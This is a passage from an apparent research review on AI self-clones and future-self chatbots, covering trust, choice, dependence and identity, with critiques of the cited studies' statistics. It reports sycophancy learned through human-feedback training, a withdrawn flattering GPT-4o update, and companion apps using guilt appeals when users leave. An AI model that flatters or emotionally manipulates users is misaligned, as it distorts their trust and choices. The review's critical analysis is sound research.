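On average, a chatbot that praised users seemed less authentic when it agreed with them, while one that did not praise them seemed more authentic when it agreed. This interaction was significant (p = 0.033), which suggests that the effect of agreement depends on tone. The paper also describes the difference with praise as significant, but its averages and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.09 with praise and about 0.19 without it, so the results don't establish what agreement does in either tone.

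The abstract also reports that flattering agreement reduced trust, but the evidence for this is indirect. Sun and Wang used a mediation analysis, which estimated how much of the effect on trust was explained by perceived authenticity. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same survey after the chat, so anyone who enjoyed the conversation might have given high scores for both.

People also felt less irritated and less inclined to argue with a chatbot that took their side (p = 0.004), and the analysis linked this to greater belief in its reliability. A flattering chatbot could therefore gain some trust by causing less irritation and lose some by seeming fake. Directly comparing trust across the four groups would show which effect is larger.

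The difference in tone may also have been too subtle to produce a clear result. Participants rated the chatbots that praised them as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81).

The comments show how differently people can interpret agreement. One man who had received both praise and agreement compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another, whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone, did not think it was programmed to agree and wrote, "I think I was making good points". If his reaction is typical, people are least likely to notice agreement when it is neutral in tone, and such agreement also flatters their judgement most.

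### A voice or face like one's own

In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025), people rated human voices like their own as more trustworthy and likeable. The researchers measured similarity with software designed to verify a speaker's identity. Voices close to the average of many speakers had no such advantage.

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, and her colleagues have studied whether a voice similar to the listener's helps to sell things. *A Threat or a Promise?*, a set of essays on consumer technology, appears to describe the same research. In five laboratory studies, people trusted a human or AI voice more, and were more likely to accept its recommendation, when its timbre (the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch) was closer to their own.

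The essays also cover 2,791 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where pitches in a more average voice raised more money. The researcher could not record the backers, so she used the average voice as a stand-in for a voice like theirs. Jaggy and colleagues found that average voices did not seem more trustworthy, which makes this part of the argument less convincing. The laboratory studies are better evidence because they compared the recommender's voice with the actual listener's.

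In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, Hyun said that the AI voices in the experiments were similar to participants' voices but not identical. She suspects that a closer copy could seem creepy, especially if customers learned that a company was using it to persuade them. She also said that similarity matters most when people have no other way to judge what they hear. This fits the Kickstarter results, where the voice mattered less for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed.

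*Your Robot, My Voice* (Kuch, Heisler and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that spoke in a clone of the participant's own voice. Fifty people in Germany talked with a robot head, rehearsing the same scripted conversation about a meeting with each of three robot voices: the clone, a voice that earlier researchers had developed to suit the robot's face, and a voice chosen to be unlike the participant's. The researchers did not mention the clone until the end.

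On a five-point scale, likeability averaged 3.61 for the clone, 3.57 for the voice designed for the robot and 3.18 for the dissimilar voice. The clone was reliably more likeable than the dissimilar voice, but not the designed one. The dissimilar voice was usually an exaggerated voice of the opposite gender, and some participants said it sounded like a film actor or a cowboy, so they may have rated it lower because it was odd. The experiment also measured liking, not trust.

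Only eight of the 50 participants said they had noticed a clone of their own voice, and seven of them identified it correctly. Once the researchers told everyone that one of the voices was a clone, 38 picked the right one. So during the conversation, most people experienced the robot as an assistant similar to them, even though it was using their own voice. People might react differently to a clone that introduces itself as them.

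Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray studied trust more directly, in an experiment on how a voice clone can increase consumers' trust in a chatbot. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses the experiment as an example of similarity-attraction. The reviewer worries that companies could use such cues to gain trust without making their chatbots any more truthful.

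A cloned voice might also seem trustworthy because it is familiar, even if it isn't the user's own. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices of other people whom participants knew in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*. In the larger of two studies, 65 people rated a social media personality they followed, then rated a virtual character that spoke in a clone of that person's voice or in a stranger's.

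The character's trust rating did not reliably move closer to the real person's when the character used the familiar voice, as it should have if trust carried over. Only the extraversion rating did, and that weak result (p = 0.041) could easily be chance because the study ran eight separate tests without correction. Participants often complained about the character's stiff face, so their opinion of the real person might have carried over more to a more convincing character. The study also did not test whether a familiar voice raises trust in general, because if trust carried over, someone who distrusted the celebrity would distrust the character too.

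There is less evidence on faces. *Avatar Visual Similarity for Social HCI* (2024) found that people identified more with an avatar when its face was closer to their own. In *CyberSelf* (2026), users of a virtual-reality system found a double with their own face and cloned voice recognisable. Recognising oneself in a character is different from believing what it says. In the trial by Albrecht and colleagues, trust did not differ between text, voice and an animated face. An experiment could test the effect of the face alone by giving the same advice through the user's face and through a stranger's.

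### How an ordinary assistant comes to resemble its user

An assistant can end up sharing a user's opinions even if the company behind it didn't plan this. Eder and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, including through memory. If a user often criticises animal research, an assistant that remembers her past conversations may emphasise the points she is likely to accept when she asks about a new drug. Instructions to be positive and helpful can have a similar effect.

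Training is another reason models agree with users. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree even when those people are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people were more satisfied with a model that took their side. A company that trained its next model on those ratings would reward agreement, even if it didn't intend to.

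In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was "overly flattering or agreeable". According to Sun and Wang, the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on users' short-term satisfaction.

Rahman and Desai also measured the default personalities of several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models scored at or near the maximum for agreeableness and openness, which suggests that they showed much the same friendly personality to everyone instead of copying each user's. An ordinary assistant is therefore more likely to come to share its users' opinions than their personalities, and shared opinions are the kind of likeness with the best evidence of raising trust.

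A sycophantic assistant can support animal research with one user and oppose it with another, and both may conclude that it thinks like them. Each user sees only her own conversations, so she can't easily tell that this is happening. To check, she could ask the same question from a new account, or claim to hold the opposite view and see whether the answer changes.

Memory could make it harder to spot an assistant that adjusts its views to match the user's. The chatbots in Sun and Wang's experiment started out balanced and then shifted to the participant's side, so an attentive person could notice the change. An assistant that has the user's opinion stored from earlier conversations can agree from its first sentence. The experiment may therefore overstate how suspicious people would be of an assistant they have used for months.

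Personality scores and a withdrawn update do not show how often current assistants adjust their opinions to particular users. Eder and colleagues call this an open question. Measuring how often it happens would require comparing a model's answers to the same questions with and without a user's history, then checking whether the history shifts the answers toward that user's opinions.

### Higher trust is not better-placed trust

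Trust in a system is useful only if it matches how dependable the system is. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people rated a model as more intelligent and capable when it agreed with them. The same model was used throughout, with different instructions to make it agree or disagree, and each side of every motion had both supporters and opponents among the participants. The model's abilities did not change, so the higher ratings cannot reflect better judgement of its reliability.

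The topics make it hard to say who trusted the model too much, because a question such as whether the rich should pay more tax has no correct answer to check against. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used factual questions instead. They gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its manner was warm than if it was neutral, even though they could check its answers online. They also cite a study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

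Neither study matched the AI to its user, so they are not direct evidence about resemblance. But people in the experiment by Eder and colleagues also found agreeing models warmer, which makes it plausible that shared opinions would have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by having an assistant agree or disagree with each person about politics and then answer unrelated factual questions, some of them wrongly. If agreement made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers, they would trust the assistant more but be no better at telling when it was right.

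## Do AI selves steer people's choices or make them dependent?

Talking to AI future selves can change what people say they will choose, at least when they talk to more than one or hear about an option they had not considered. Nobody has followed these people to see what they actually did. No study has measured whether AI selves make people dependent. Trials of companion chatbots give some reason for concern, but those chatbots are not presented as versions of the user.

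### Meeting the doctor and the engineer

The main experiment on choices is *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, by a team that includes several of the designers of Future You. The team asked 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, to name an important decision for the coming year between two options, A and B. Over a third of the decisions concerned education, and about a quarter concerned careers. One participant was choosing between medical school and trading currencies full time, and another between law school and starting a family.

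Participants said which option they were leaning towards, described the life they hoped to have in 30 years, and supplied a photo and a voice recording. The team randomly assigned them to five groups. The first group talked to a future self who had taken option A, the second to one who had taken option B, and the third to both. The fourth group talked to both, plus a future self who had taken a path the software proposed. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a passion for teaching might meet themselves as a bioengineering professor. The fifth group, the control, thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to move on.

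Each future self had an aged, animated version of the participant's face, a clone of their voice and a background that matched the path, such as a clinic for the doctor. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the replies. Most people talked for seven to ten minutes in total, so those who met three future selves had about three minutes with each.

### How many people changed their minds

The table compares the share of each group that changed their choice with the share of the control group that made the same change. The team names Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The last column shows p-values recalculated from the published percentages using a two-sided version of that test.

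| Future selves met | People | Change | Control group | Reported p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | 18.4% moved to A | 8.1% | 0.068 | 0.31 |
| B only | 39 | 15.4% moved to B | 5.3% | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| A and B | 38 | 34.2% moved to A or B | 10.8% | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| A, B and a new option | 40 | 20.0% chose the new option | 2.7% | 0.019 | 0.030 |

According to the abstract, meeting a single future self "significantly increased" shifts towards its option. But the reported p-values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the recalculated ones are far above it. Seven of 38 people moved to option A after meeting the option A future self, compared with three of 37 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also gives two figures for the share of the control group that moved to option B, 5.3% and 2.7%. Even with the lower figure, the recalculated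 p-value for option B is about 0.11.

The results for the other two groups are more robust. Their reported p-values match a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, but both results remain significant with a two-sided test.

It is still quite possible that meeting a single future self affects people's choices. Before the conversations, 107 of the 192 participants already leaned towards option A and so could not move to it. If the 38 people who met the option A self were split in the same proportion, only about 17 of them could have moved, and seven did. An experiment that recruited only people leaning the other way would need far fewer participants to test this.

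The 34.2% includes moves in either direction, while the figures for single future selves include only moves towards the option shown, so comparing them doesn't establish that meeting two future selves changes more minds than meeting one.

The conversations had little detectable effect on how people felt about their choices. The groups did not differ reliably in how much inner conflict or control they felt. Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the others, but this difference was not reliable either. Quietly thinking about a decision seems to bring people about as close to their future selves as talking to an AI version of them.

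### What participants said about persuasion

Participants rated how persuasive they found the experience, but the paper includes no quotes from them about this. Each extra point on the persuasiveness scale was associated with about 35% higher odds of switching. The team calls persuasiveness a significant predictor, although its p-value was 0.074. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings may be a result of switching rather than a cause.

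People who started with a stronger sense of control over their lives also seemed more likely to switch (p = 0.062). If that result holds up, it would be slight evidence against the fear that future selves mainly sway people who feel helpless. The clearest result was that people who switched reported weaker intentions to follow through on their new choice (p = 0.001). Pataranutaporn told Science News that it remains to be seen whether people stick with their choices (*Struggling with a hard life choice?*).

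### Wider choice or steering?

Eight of the 40 people who met a third future self chose its path. The team describes this as expanding human choice, and there is a good case for that. People who frame a decision as A or B can easily overlook other options, and this experiment required that framing. The software based its proposal on what each person had said they valued and showed it beside the two original options. Thirty-two people turned it down. Most people would call it helpful if a friend asked, "Have you thought about teaching engineering?"

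But a friend who suggested a new path would not also produce a contented professor with the listener's own face and voice. The same language model suggested the path and then made up the only evidence that it would work out. Participants could not see which other paths it might have suggested. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that companies can lure people to worse options because those options are shiny and new. Someone tired of going back and forth between two options might also seize on a third out of relief.

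According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self*, the team designed the future selves as sounding boards and kept them from making suggestions. This limits their influence less than it might seem, because showing a user her future self as a happy bioengineering professor amounts to recommending that career, even if the chatbot never tells her what to do.

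The comparison with the control group can't separate the effect of the AI self from the effect of suggesting a third path. The 20% accepted a specific idea, while the 2.7% in the control group had to think of one themselves. A single written sentence suggesting the bioengineering career might have worked just as well. Van Baal would have preferred the control group to talk to another person, as people facing hard decisions usually do.

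On this evidence, the third future self modestly widened choice, since some people seriously considered an option they had not listed. This does not show whether the option was good for them. An experiment could address that question by offering some people a path that fits their values well and others a path that fits poorly, with equally happy future selves for both. If people accepted the well-fitting paths and rejected the poorly fitting ones, they would be using the conversation to choose, but if they accepted both equally often, the future self would be steering them.

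The philosopher Ruth Chang, of the University of Oxford, thinks more information is often the wrong remedy when people struggle to decide. She argues that in a hard choice neither option is better overall and the two are "on a par". A person decides by committing to one path, and so to being a certain kind of person. If she is right, there is no mistake for a persuasive future self to correct, and the user's own commitment matters. The people who switched had weak intentions, which suggests that many had not made that commitment. Chang is developing her own chatbot, with exercises that take hours and cover how each option might turn out well or badly.

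### Memories written from a prompt

A future self seems to have an advantage over other advisers because it appears to have lived through what the user is facing. It speaks in the past tense, gives details and recalls the user's doubts. The decision study's prompts include the phrase "I remember wondering if I had made the right choice at your age". People normally give weight to such testimony because the speaker learned something from the experience.

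An AI future self hasn't experienced the future it describes. As with Future You, the software follows its designers' instructions to turn the user's hopes into memories. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an aspiring biology teacher who received a memory of taking students to a nature preserve and watching them grow curious, though the participant had never mentioned a nature preserve. The detail makes the career feel more real but isn't evidence that it would go well.

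In the decision study, the researchers told the model to portray the best realistic version of each path and avoid bad outcomes, because imagining them can increase distress. This is a reasonable precaution for a short online experiment, but it means the future self would be happy whether the user chose to become a doctor or an engineer, so its happiness is not evidence that the user chose well.

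Participants nevertheless gave their highest rating, 5.85 out of 7, to the future selves' descriptions of achievements and satisfaction with life, which the model had made up. They rated the realistic faces 5.33.

Suppose the 25-year-old who hopes to teach biology now works in a laboratory and is deciding whether to leave. She gives the same answers to two versions of a future-self chatbot that have different prompts. The table shows how their responses might differ.

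| | Prompt promising success | Prompt stressing setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Describe how this choice worked out well | Describe what went wrong and how you coped |
| Generated memory | A struggling student passed biology and thanked me years later | Rent took half my pay, and I nearly quit in my second winter |
| Advice | Resign and start training this autumn | Save six months' rent and try a term as a classroom assistant first |

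Both versions would sound as if they came from experience, but neither would be based on more knowledge of her future than the other. The second is no more truthful, since the model also invented the rent, but it may be more useful because it gives her something to check. She would probably see only one version, with no sign that a different instruction would have produced different advice.

Assumptions built into the model may also affect an AI self's advice. Science News describes preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people on higher incomes to dream big and those on lower incomes to take fewer risks. If a future-self chatbot did the same, two users with identical hopes could hear different life stories because their incomes differ.

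An AI self may carry more authority because it speaks as the user. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani and colleagues warn that people may treat a self-clone's replies as "privileged self-knowledge", an accurate reading of who they really are, when the replies are only one interpretation of past data. The decision study likewise argues that influence through a person's own face, voice and values is especially hard to notice or resist.

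This is plausible but untested, because the study had no matched stranger for comparison. Resemblance could even weaken the influence. Albrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found talking avatars with their own faces more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces.

### Do people come to depend on an AI self?

There is no direct evidence that people become dependent on a future-self agent or self-clone. Most of the experiments lasted a single session. The largest follow-up of a self-clone added only one more chat, and it measured engagement rather than dependence. To detect dependence, researchers would have to ask whether people feel distressed without the clone, fail to cut down, or neglect other people to use it.

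In the longer studies of related systems, users showed more signs of boredom than of compulsion. Enjoyment of the ideal-self exercise videos peaked within a week, and daily use of the scripted FutureU app fell by more than half in three weeks. But a scripted app is easier to give up than a clone that can discuss anything.

Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts and six potential users about self-clones. Some of the experts feared that people would prefer a familiar, like-minded clone to talking with others. The researchers add that users could become attached to a clone they see as "me, but better". One expert was more hopeful, predicting that anxious people could learn to reassure themselves instead of relying on others. None of the participants had used a working self-clone, and the researchers present their findings as hypotheses.

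### What trials of companion chatbots suggest

The best indirect evidence comes from two trials with 3,534 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the friendship, while the coldest were formal and distant. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

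At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, people were enjoying the chatbot less and the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure separation distress, averaged six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health.

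These effects are modest, and much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The comparison chatbots were deliberately cold, so the difference from an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed UK policy, while warmth made a 2.7-point difference. This result is relevant to AI selves because they nearly always discuss personal matters. But the reliance measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, and personal advice is much easier to act on than a policy debate, so a high score could mean that the conversation was useful.

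Other trials have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 people, and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks later.

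*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports that people asked to use AI for social and emotional purposes scored 18% higher on withdrawal by the end of the study. The published results show no such increase in the comparison group, but its members felt 18% less able to cut down, a problem that did not increase in the first group. Because each group got worse on a different question, these changes could plausibly be due to chance.

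Researchers also disagree about what counts as dependence. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026) reviewed the field in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* They call it fragmented and note that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies, as reported in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or behavioural addiction. The review was small and some of the studies covered robots or older scripted chatbots, so its conclusions may not apply to newer systems.

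Losing an AI companion can hurt even people without a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes interviews with 25 Replika users showing that updates and glitches caused grief when they changed the chatbot's apparent identity. Participants in such studies are often committed users, so the studies cannot show how common this grief is.

### How far the comparison goes

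Many people turn to companion chatbots because they are lonely. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, one user felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A future-self chatbot usually has a narrower purpose, such as helping with a career decision, so the user may have no reason to return after deciding. Talking to a version of oneself may also relieve loneliness less than talking to what seems like another person.

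On the other hand, the same study found that people tended to express dependence after they had disclosed their problems and received support. Users have to disclose things about themselves from the start to build an AI self, and most AI selves are designed to be supportive. Their makers could also copy the tactics of companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major apps used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. Nobody knows how people would respond to such an appeal from an AI that looked like their older self.

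People can also depend on an AI without feeling attached to it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults explained their dependence on chatbots in terms of constant use, efficiency and delegation. A user could get into the habit of asking her future-self chatbot before every decision because it is quick and seems to know how things turned out. If she felt no affection for it, a questionnaire about attachment would not detect her dependence.

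## Can an AI double unsettle or reshape a person's identity?

There is little evidence that an AI double disturbs people's sense of who they are, though many people expect it to. The best-known fears come from interviews about hypothetical clones. People who have used related systems complain more often that the AI misrepresented them. In one experiment, people's descriptions of themselves shifted very slightly towards a chatbot's personality, but the chatbot was not a copy of anyone.

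### Three fears about imagined clones

In 2023, Patrick Lee, Dongwook Yoon and colleagues showed 20 people eight invented scenarios about AI clones and asked how these might affect their view of themselves and their relationships. Yoon summarised three fears in The Conversation.

The researchers called the first "doppelgänger-phobia". Participants worried about misuse, such as a clone exploiting their identity or taking their place, as well as the dread of meeting one's double that the name suggests. Yoon told Dazed that the term describes how people feel on realising that clones "can commodify human identity". These worries are reasonable, but they are mostly about what other people or companies might do, and someone whose identity has been stolen can still be sure of who they are.

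The second fear, "identity fragmentation", was that a copy would make participants less unique and upset their sense of being one coherent person. The third, "living memories", was that people who interact with a clone of someone they know might form a false picture of that person or grow too attached to the clone.

These labels are the researchers' names for reactions to stories, not diagnoses. Like the story-completion study of self-clones, such interviews can show which dangers people think of, but not whether someone who owned a clone for a year would feel fragmented, get used to it or forget about it. Later writers sometimes treat the fears as established risks. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025), a conceptual paper on clones of living people, calls fragmentation a "central concern" and supports this with argument rather than new data.

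### Seeing one's own face

People's discomfort at a copy of their own face is easier to test, and the results so far are mixed. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Media Clones* that earlier research on doubles found effects ranging from "intense eeriness" to better mental and physical health. In the experiment that Albrecht and colleagues cite, talking avatars with people's own faces seemed especially uncanny, but most people in the Bath exercise study enjoyed the workout more when they saw their own face.

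The two systems differed in ways that could explain this. A talking avatar generates its own replies, while the figure in an exercise video only demonstrates what the viewer is about to try. Speech also gives the software more chances to go wrong, for example when the lip movements are out of sync with the words.

Familiarity may matter as well. People know their own faces so well that they notice small errors they would miss in a stranger's. If familiarity is the cause, a slightly wrong copy of a close friend's face should be just as disturbing, and the effect would have little to do with the self. An experiment could compare the participant's own face, a friend's and a stranger's, all animated by the same software.

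If AI doubles make people uneasy because the copies are flawed, as the uncanny valley suggests, better technology should reduce the discomfort. If people instead fear being replaced, a perfect copy should frighten them most. Under either explanation, eeriness ratings measure only unease about the image, not whether people become less sure of who they are.

### Keeping up with one's clone

Liu and colleagues studied whether people might start to imitate their own AI clones. They interviewed 14 social media users about eight ideas for clones, such as one that chats with visitors to a user's profile, comments on friends' posts or turns down invitations. Six of the 14 then supplied 100 of their own messages, which the researchers used to build chatbots with GPT-4. Three friends of each person talked to the chatbot for five minutes and were interviewed. Finally, the six read what their clones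 had said.

Participants gave two reasons why they might copy a clone. One was self-improvement. A man said that picking up only traits he already wanted to work on would be "more like personal growth" than a threat to his identity. The other reason was consistency. If a clone had been lively and attentive with someone, its owner might feel obliged to act the same way in person, even if it did not come naturally. Liu and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between how people see themselves and how they act an "identity gap".

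According to the abstract, users "tend to behave more like their clones", but in the interviews some people only expected to. Nobody had let a clone act on their real accounts, and the six who had working clones had only read the logs of three short chats. The participant quoted on the pressure to be consistent was one of the friends, who had talked to somebody else's clone and was imagining having her own.

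Participants also doubted that one clone could handle all their relationships. One said he might tell a childhood friend things he wouldn't tell a colleague he met last week. A clone trained on conversations with the friend might use the same tone with the colleague. Liu and colleagues argue that this could reduce a many-sided identity to a single dimension. "Fragmentation" is a poor name for this problem, because the clone would show only one side of its owner.

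The friends' reactions suggest that a clone could also affect its owner by changing what other people expect of her. One friend asked a clone for the worst film it had ever watched, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew that the real person had never seen it. Another said that the gap between a clone's behaviour and the real person's felt like being "catfished", or deceived by a false online identity. Close friends could catch such errors, but several people said that a clone would shape their impression of someone they barely knew. If new acquaintances expect the cheerful person they met in the chat, the owner may find it easier to play along, even if she has never looked at her clone. Testing this would require a study of real accounts over months.

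### When an AI rewrites the user's story

For *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 young adults, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh interpretations with more balanced ones. For example, "I failed" might become "I am learning". Participants rated their own text, then rated the AI's version, edited it while thinking aloud, and gave an interview. The session took about an hour.

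| Rating | Scale | Average change | Share who reported a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1 to 5 | −0.61 | 61% |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 | 75% |
| The text fits the person I want to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 54% |
| The text fits who I am now | 1 to 5 | −1.29 | 68% |
| The text feels like mine | 1 to 5 | −1.93 | 79% |

The rewritten accounts moved closer to the participants' ideal selves and further from their current ones. Ownership fell more than any other measure on the five-point scales, but this was also the least surprising change, because the rewrite was compared with an account the participant had written alone a few minutes earlier, and any editor would have caused some drop. There was also no control group, so people may have felt calmer partly because they had written about the problem and some time had passed. A better study would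 give some participants a version rewritten by a therapist and ask others to reframe their own account.

The interviews are more informative about identity than the ratings. Yang and colleagues found that people understood the AI in three ways. Some called it a mirror that reflected their own thoughts in clearer words. One was relieved that the AI could follow his thoughts, because it made him feel like "quite a normal person". Others saw another self, usually a more positive one. This could be inspiring, but one participant compared it to "watching myself act in a TV drama", and another wanted to ask the AI, "Why are you trying to be me?" A third group treated the text as outside advice, despite the sentences beginning with "I". One of them did not care what the AI thought "because it doesn't think".

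Yang and colleagues link these reactions to how closely the text resembled the user. In their account, users saw the text as a mirror when it resembled them closely, as another self when it resembled them partly, and as an outside adviser when it resembled them only weakly. This is plausible, but they inferred the degree of resemblance from the interviews instead of measuring or varying it. Their definition of resemblance also includes whether the AI's suggestions fitted the user's values and felt attainable. People tend to accept such suggestions from anyone, so the finding that resemblance made the text easier to accept is partly true by definition.

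The same person could have more than one of the three reactions. The participant who was amazed that the AI had understood them also complained that it was "putting words in my mouth". They accepted the sentence that described their feelings but objected to one that committed them to embracing their identity, which they did not feel confident saying out loud. Another participant said that the rewrite had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". People seemed fairly willing to let an AI restate what they had said, but objected when it made promises for them or tidied up their feelings. This may be the most useful result for anyone building a self-clone.

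The ideal version could also hurt, as self-discrepancy theory predicts. One participant said the positive tone made "my dark side seem even darker". Another, whose visa prevented him from visiting his family, called a line about finding ways to stay connected "empty talk".

### Trying out identities on Character.AI

Most chatbots on Character.AI, a role-playing service, play fictional characters or celebrities rather than AI versions of the user. But users can write a persona describing who they want to be, and the chatbot then treats them as that person. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 Reddit posts about the service, using a language model to sort them into themes.

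About 5% of the posts were about personas that users had adopted. Some were "self-inserts", with the user's real appearance and a few additions, such as the power to make hot dogs appear. Others were dragons or ghosts. One user who was already questioning their gender tried out he/him pronouns with the chatbots, loved how it felt and concluded that they were trans. A lesbian user enjoyed romances with male characters because the character she played was not herself.

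Many of these users spent a lot of effort correcting the chatbot rather than passively absorbing an identity from it. One user's persona was taller than the chatbot's character, but the chatbot kept describing its character as the taller one. Another user had to add blood and bones to their persona description before the chatbots stopped calling them an AI. Ma and colleagues describe users as both performers and directors, which fits these examples.

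Some posts also touch on the third fear in the study by Lee and colleagues. About 1% of the posts were about chatbots based on people or pets who had died. One user had recreated a late girlfriend and found comfort in it while knowing it was not real. Another warned that the chatbot's slightly different personality could overwrite the real memories, and the user would lose her a second time. The worry therefore occurs to people who use such chatbots as well as to people who imagine them, but the posts don't show that anyone's memories changed.

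Fan forum posts are a poor measure of how common these experiences are, because people with unremarkable chats have little to write about. The researchers also collected the highest-ranked posts, and the language model that sorted them seems to have applied labels too broadly. In a check of 400 posts, it marked 79 as being about identity, while the researchers marked 56.

### Do self-ratings move towards an AI's personality?

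Unlike these studies, *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people's self-concept changed. Its 92 participants, all adults in the United States, rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%, before and straight after a text chat with GPT-4o that lasted nine minutes on average. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

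The chatbot had its default personality. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. They then added up the differences between each person's ratings and the AI's across all 20 traits:

distance = |person's rating of trait 1 − AI's rating| + … + |person's rating of trait 20 − AI's rating|

In the personal group, people differed from the AI by about 21 percentage points on a typical trait before the chat and about 19 afterwards. These figures are the average distances (4.19 and 3.83, counting each rating from 0 to 1) divided by 20. In the impersonal group, the gap shrank by less than one point. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026), and longer conversations were associated with slightly larger shifts.

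A shift of two points is very small compared with the usual change between the two surveys. A person's rating of a typical trait changed by about eight points, and most of that movement brought them no closer to the AI. In the personal group, 72% said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people are unaware of the influence, but few people would notice a change of two points in a hundred, whatever its cause.

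The experiment also can't show that people moved towards this AI's own personality. Twelve of the traits were positive and eight negative. Rahman and Desai found GPT-4o's default personality to be extremely agreeable, so it probably rated itself high on the good traits and low on the bad ones. Anyone who felt better about themselves after a pleasant chat about their dreams would then move closer to the AI's profile, even if its personality had no influence on them. The people whose ratings moved furthest also enjoyed the conversation most, which fits both explanations equally well. Giving some participants a gloomy or disorganised chatbot would separate the two, because a good mood could not explain ratings that moved towards those traits.

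Li and colleagues also report that participants became more alike, and warn that people who all talk to the same AI could lose some of their diversity. The average distance between two people in the personal group fell by about 5%. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but this greatly understates the uncertainty because the test treats all 1,035 pairs of participants as separate observations, when they come from only 46 people who each appear in 45 pairs.

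Researchers have found similar convergence between human conversation partners, so a real effect would not be surprising, but it is unclear whether it lasts. Li and colleagues describe the effect as a short-term shift, but think that repeated conversations could add up. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, go further and list "unconscious alignment with AI traits or beliefs" among the long-term risks of using AI. A nine-minute chat with no later follow-up cannot support that claim. Daily conversations might each move people another two points, or the shift might wear off overnight.

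Denton and colleagues argue that users' immediate reactions reveal little about how they will see themselves a year later. If people enjoy conversations more when they are drifting towards the AI, training could reward that drift, as it can reward agreement.

Moving towards an AI's personality is also different from accepting its description of oneself. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the exchanges mentioned any of the 20 traits. They cite other research on direct judgements, in which positive feedback from an AI improved people's self-concept and criticism from face-assessing software harmed it. But Future You's favourable portraits had no reliable effect on self-esteem, so one flattering description is probably not enough to change how people rate themselves overall.

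To test this directly, researchers could give each participant a self-clone with one trait altered, such as a clone somewhat more outgoing than the participant. A control group would talk to an equally outgoing chatbot that did not resemble them. If only the self-clone group rated themselves as more outgoing a week later, the double would have reshaped their self-concept in a way that an ordinary chatbot could not.

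### Building a story about oneself

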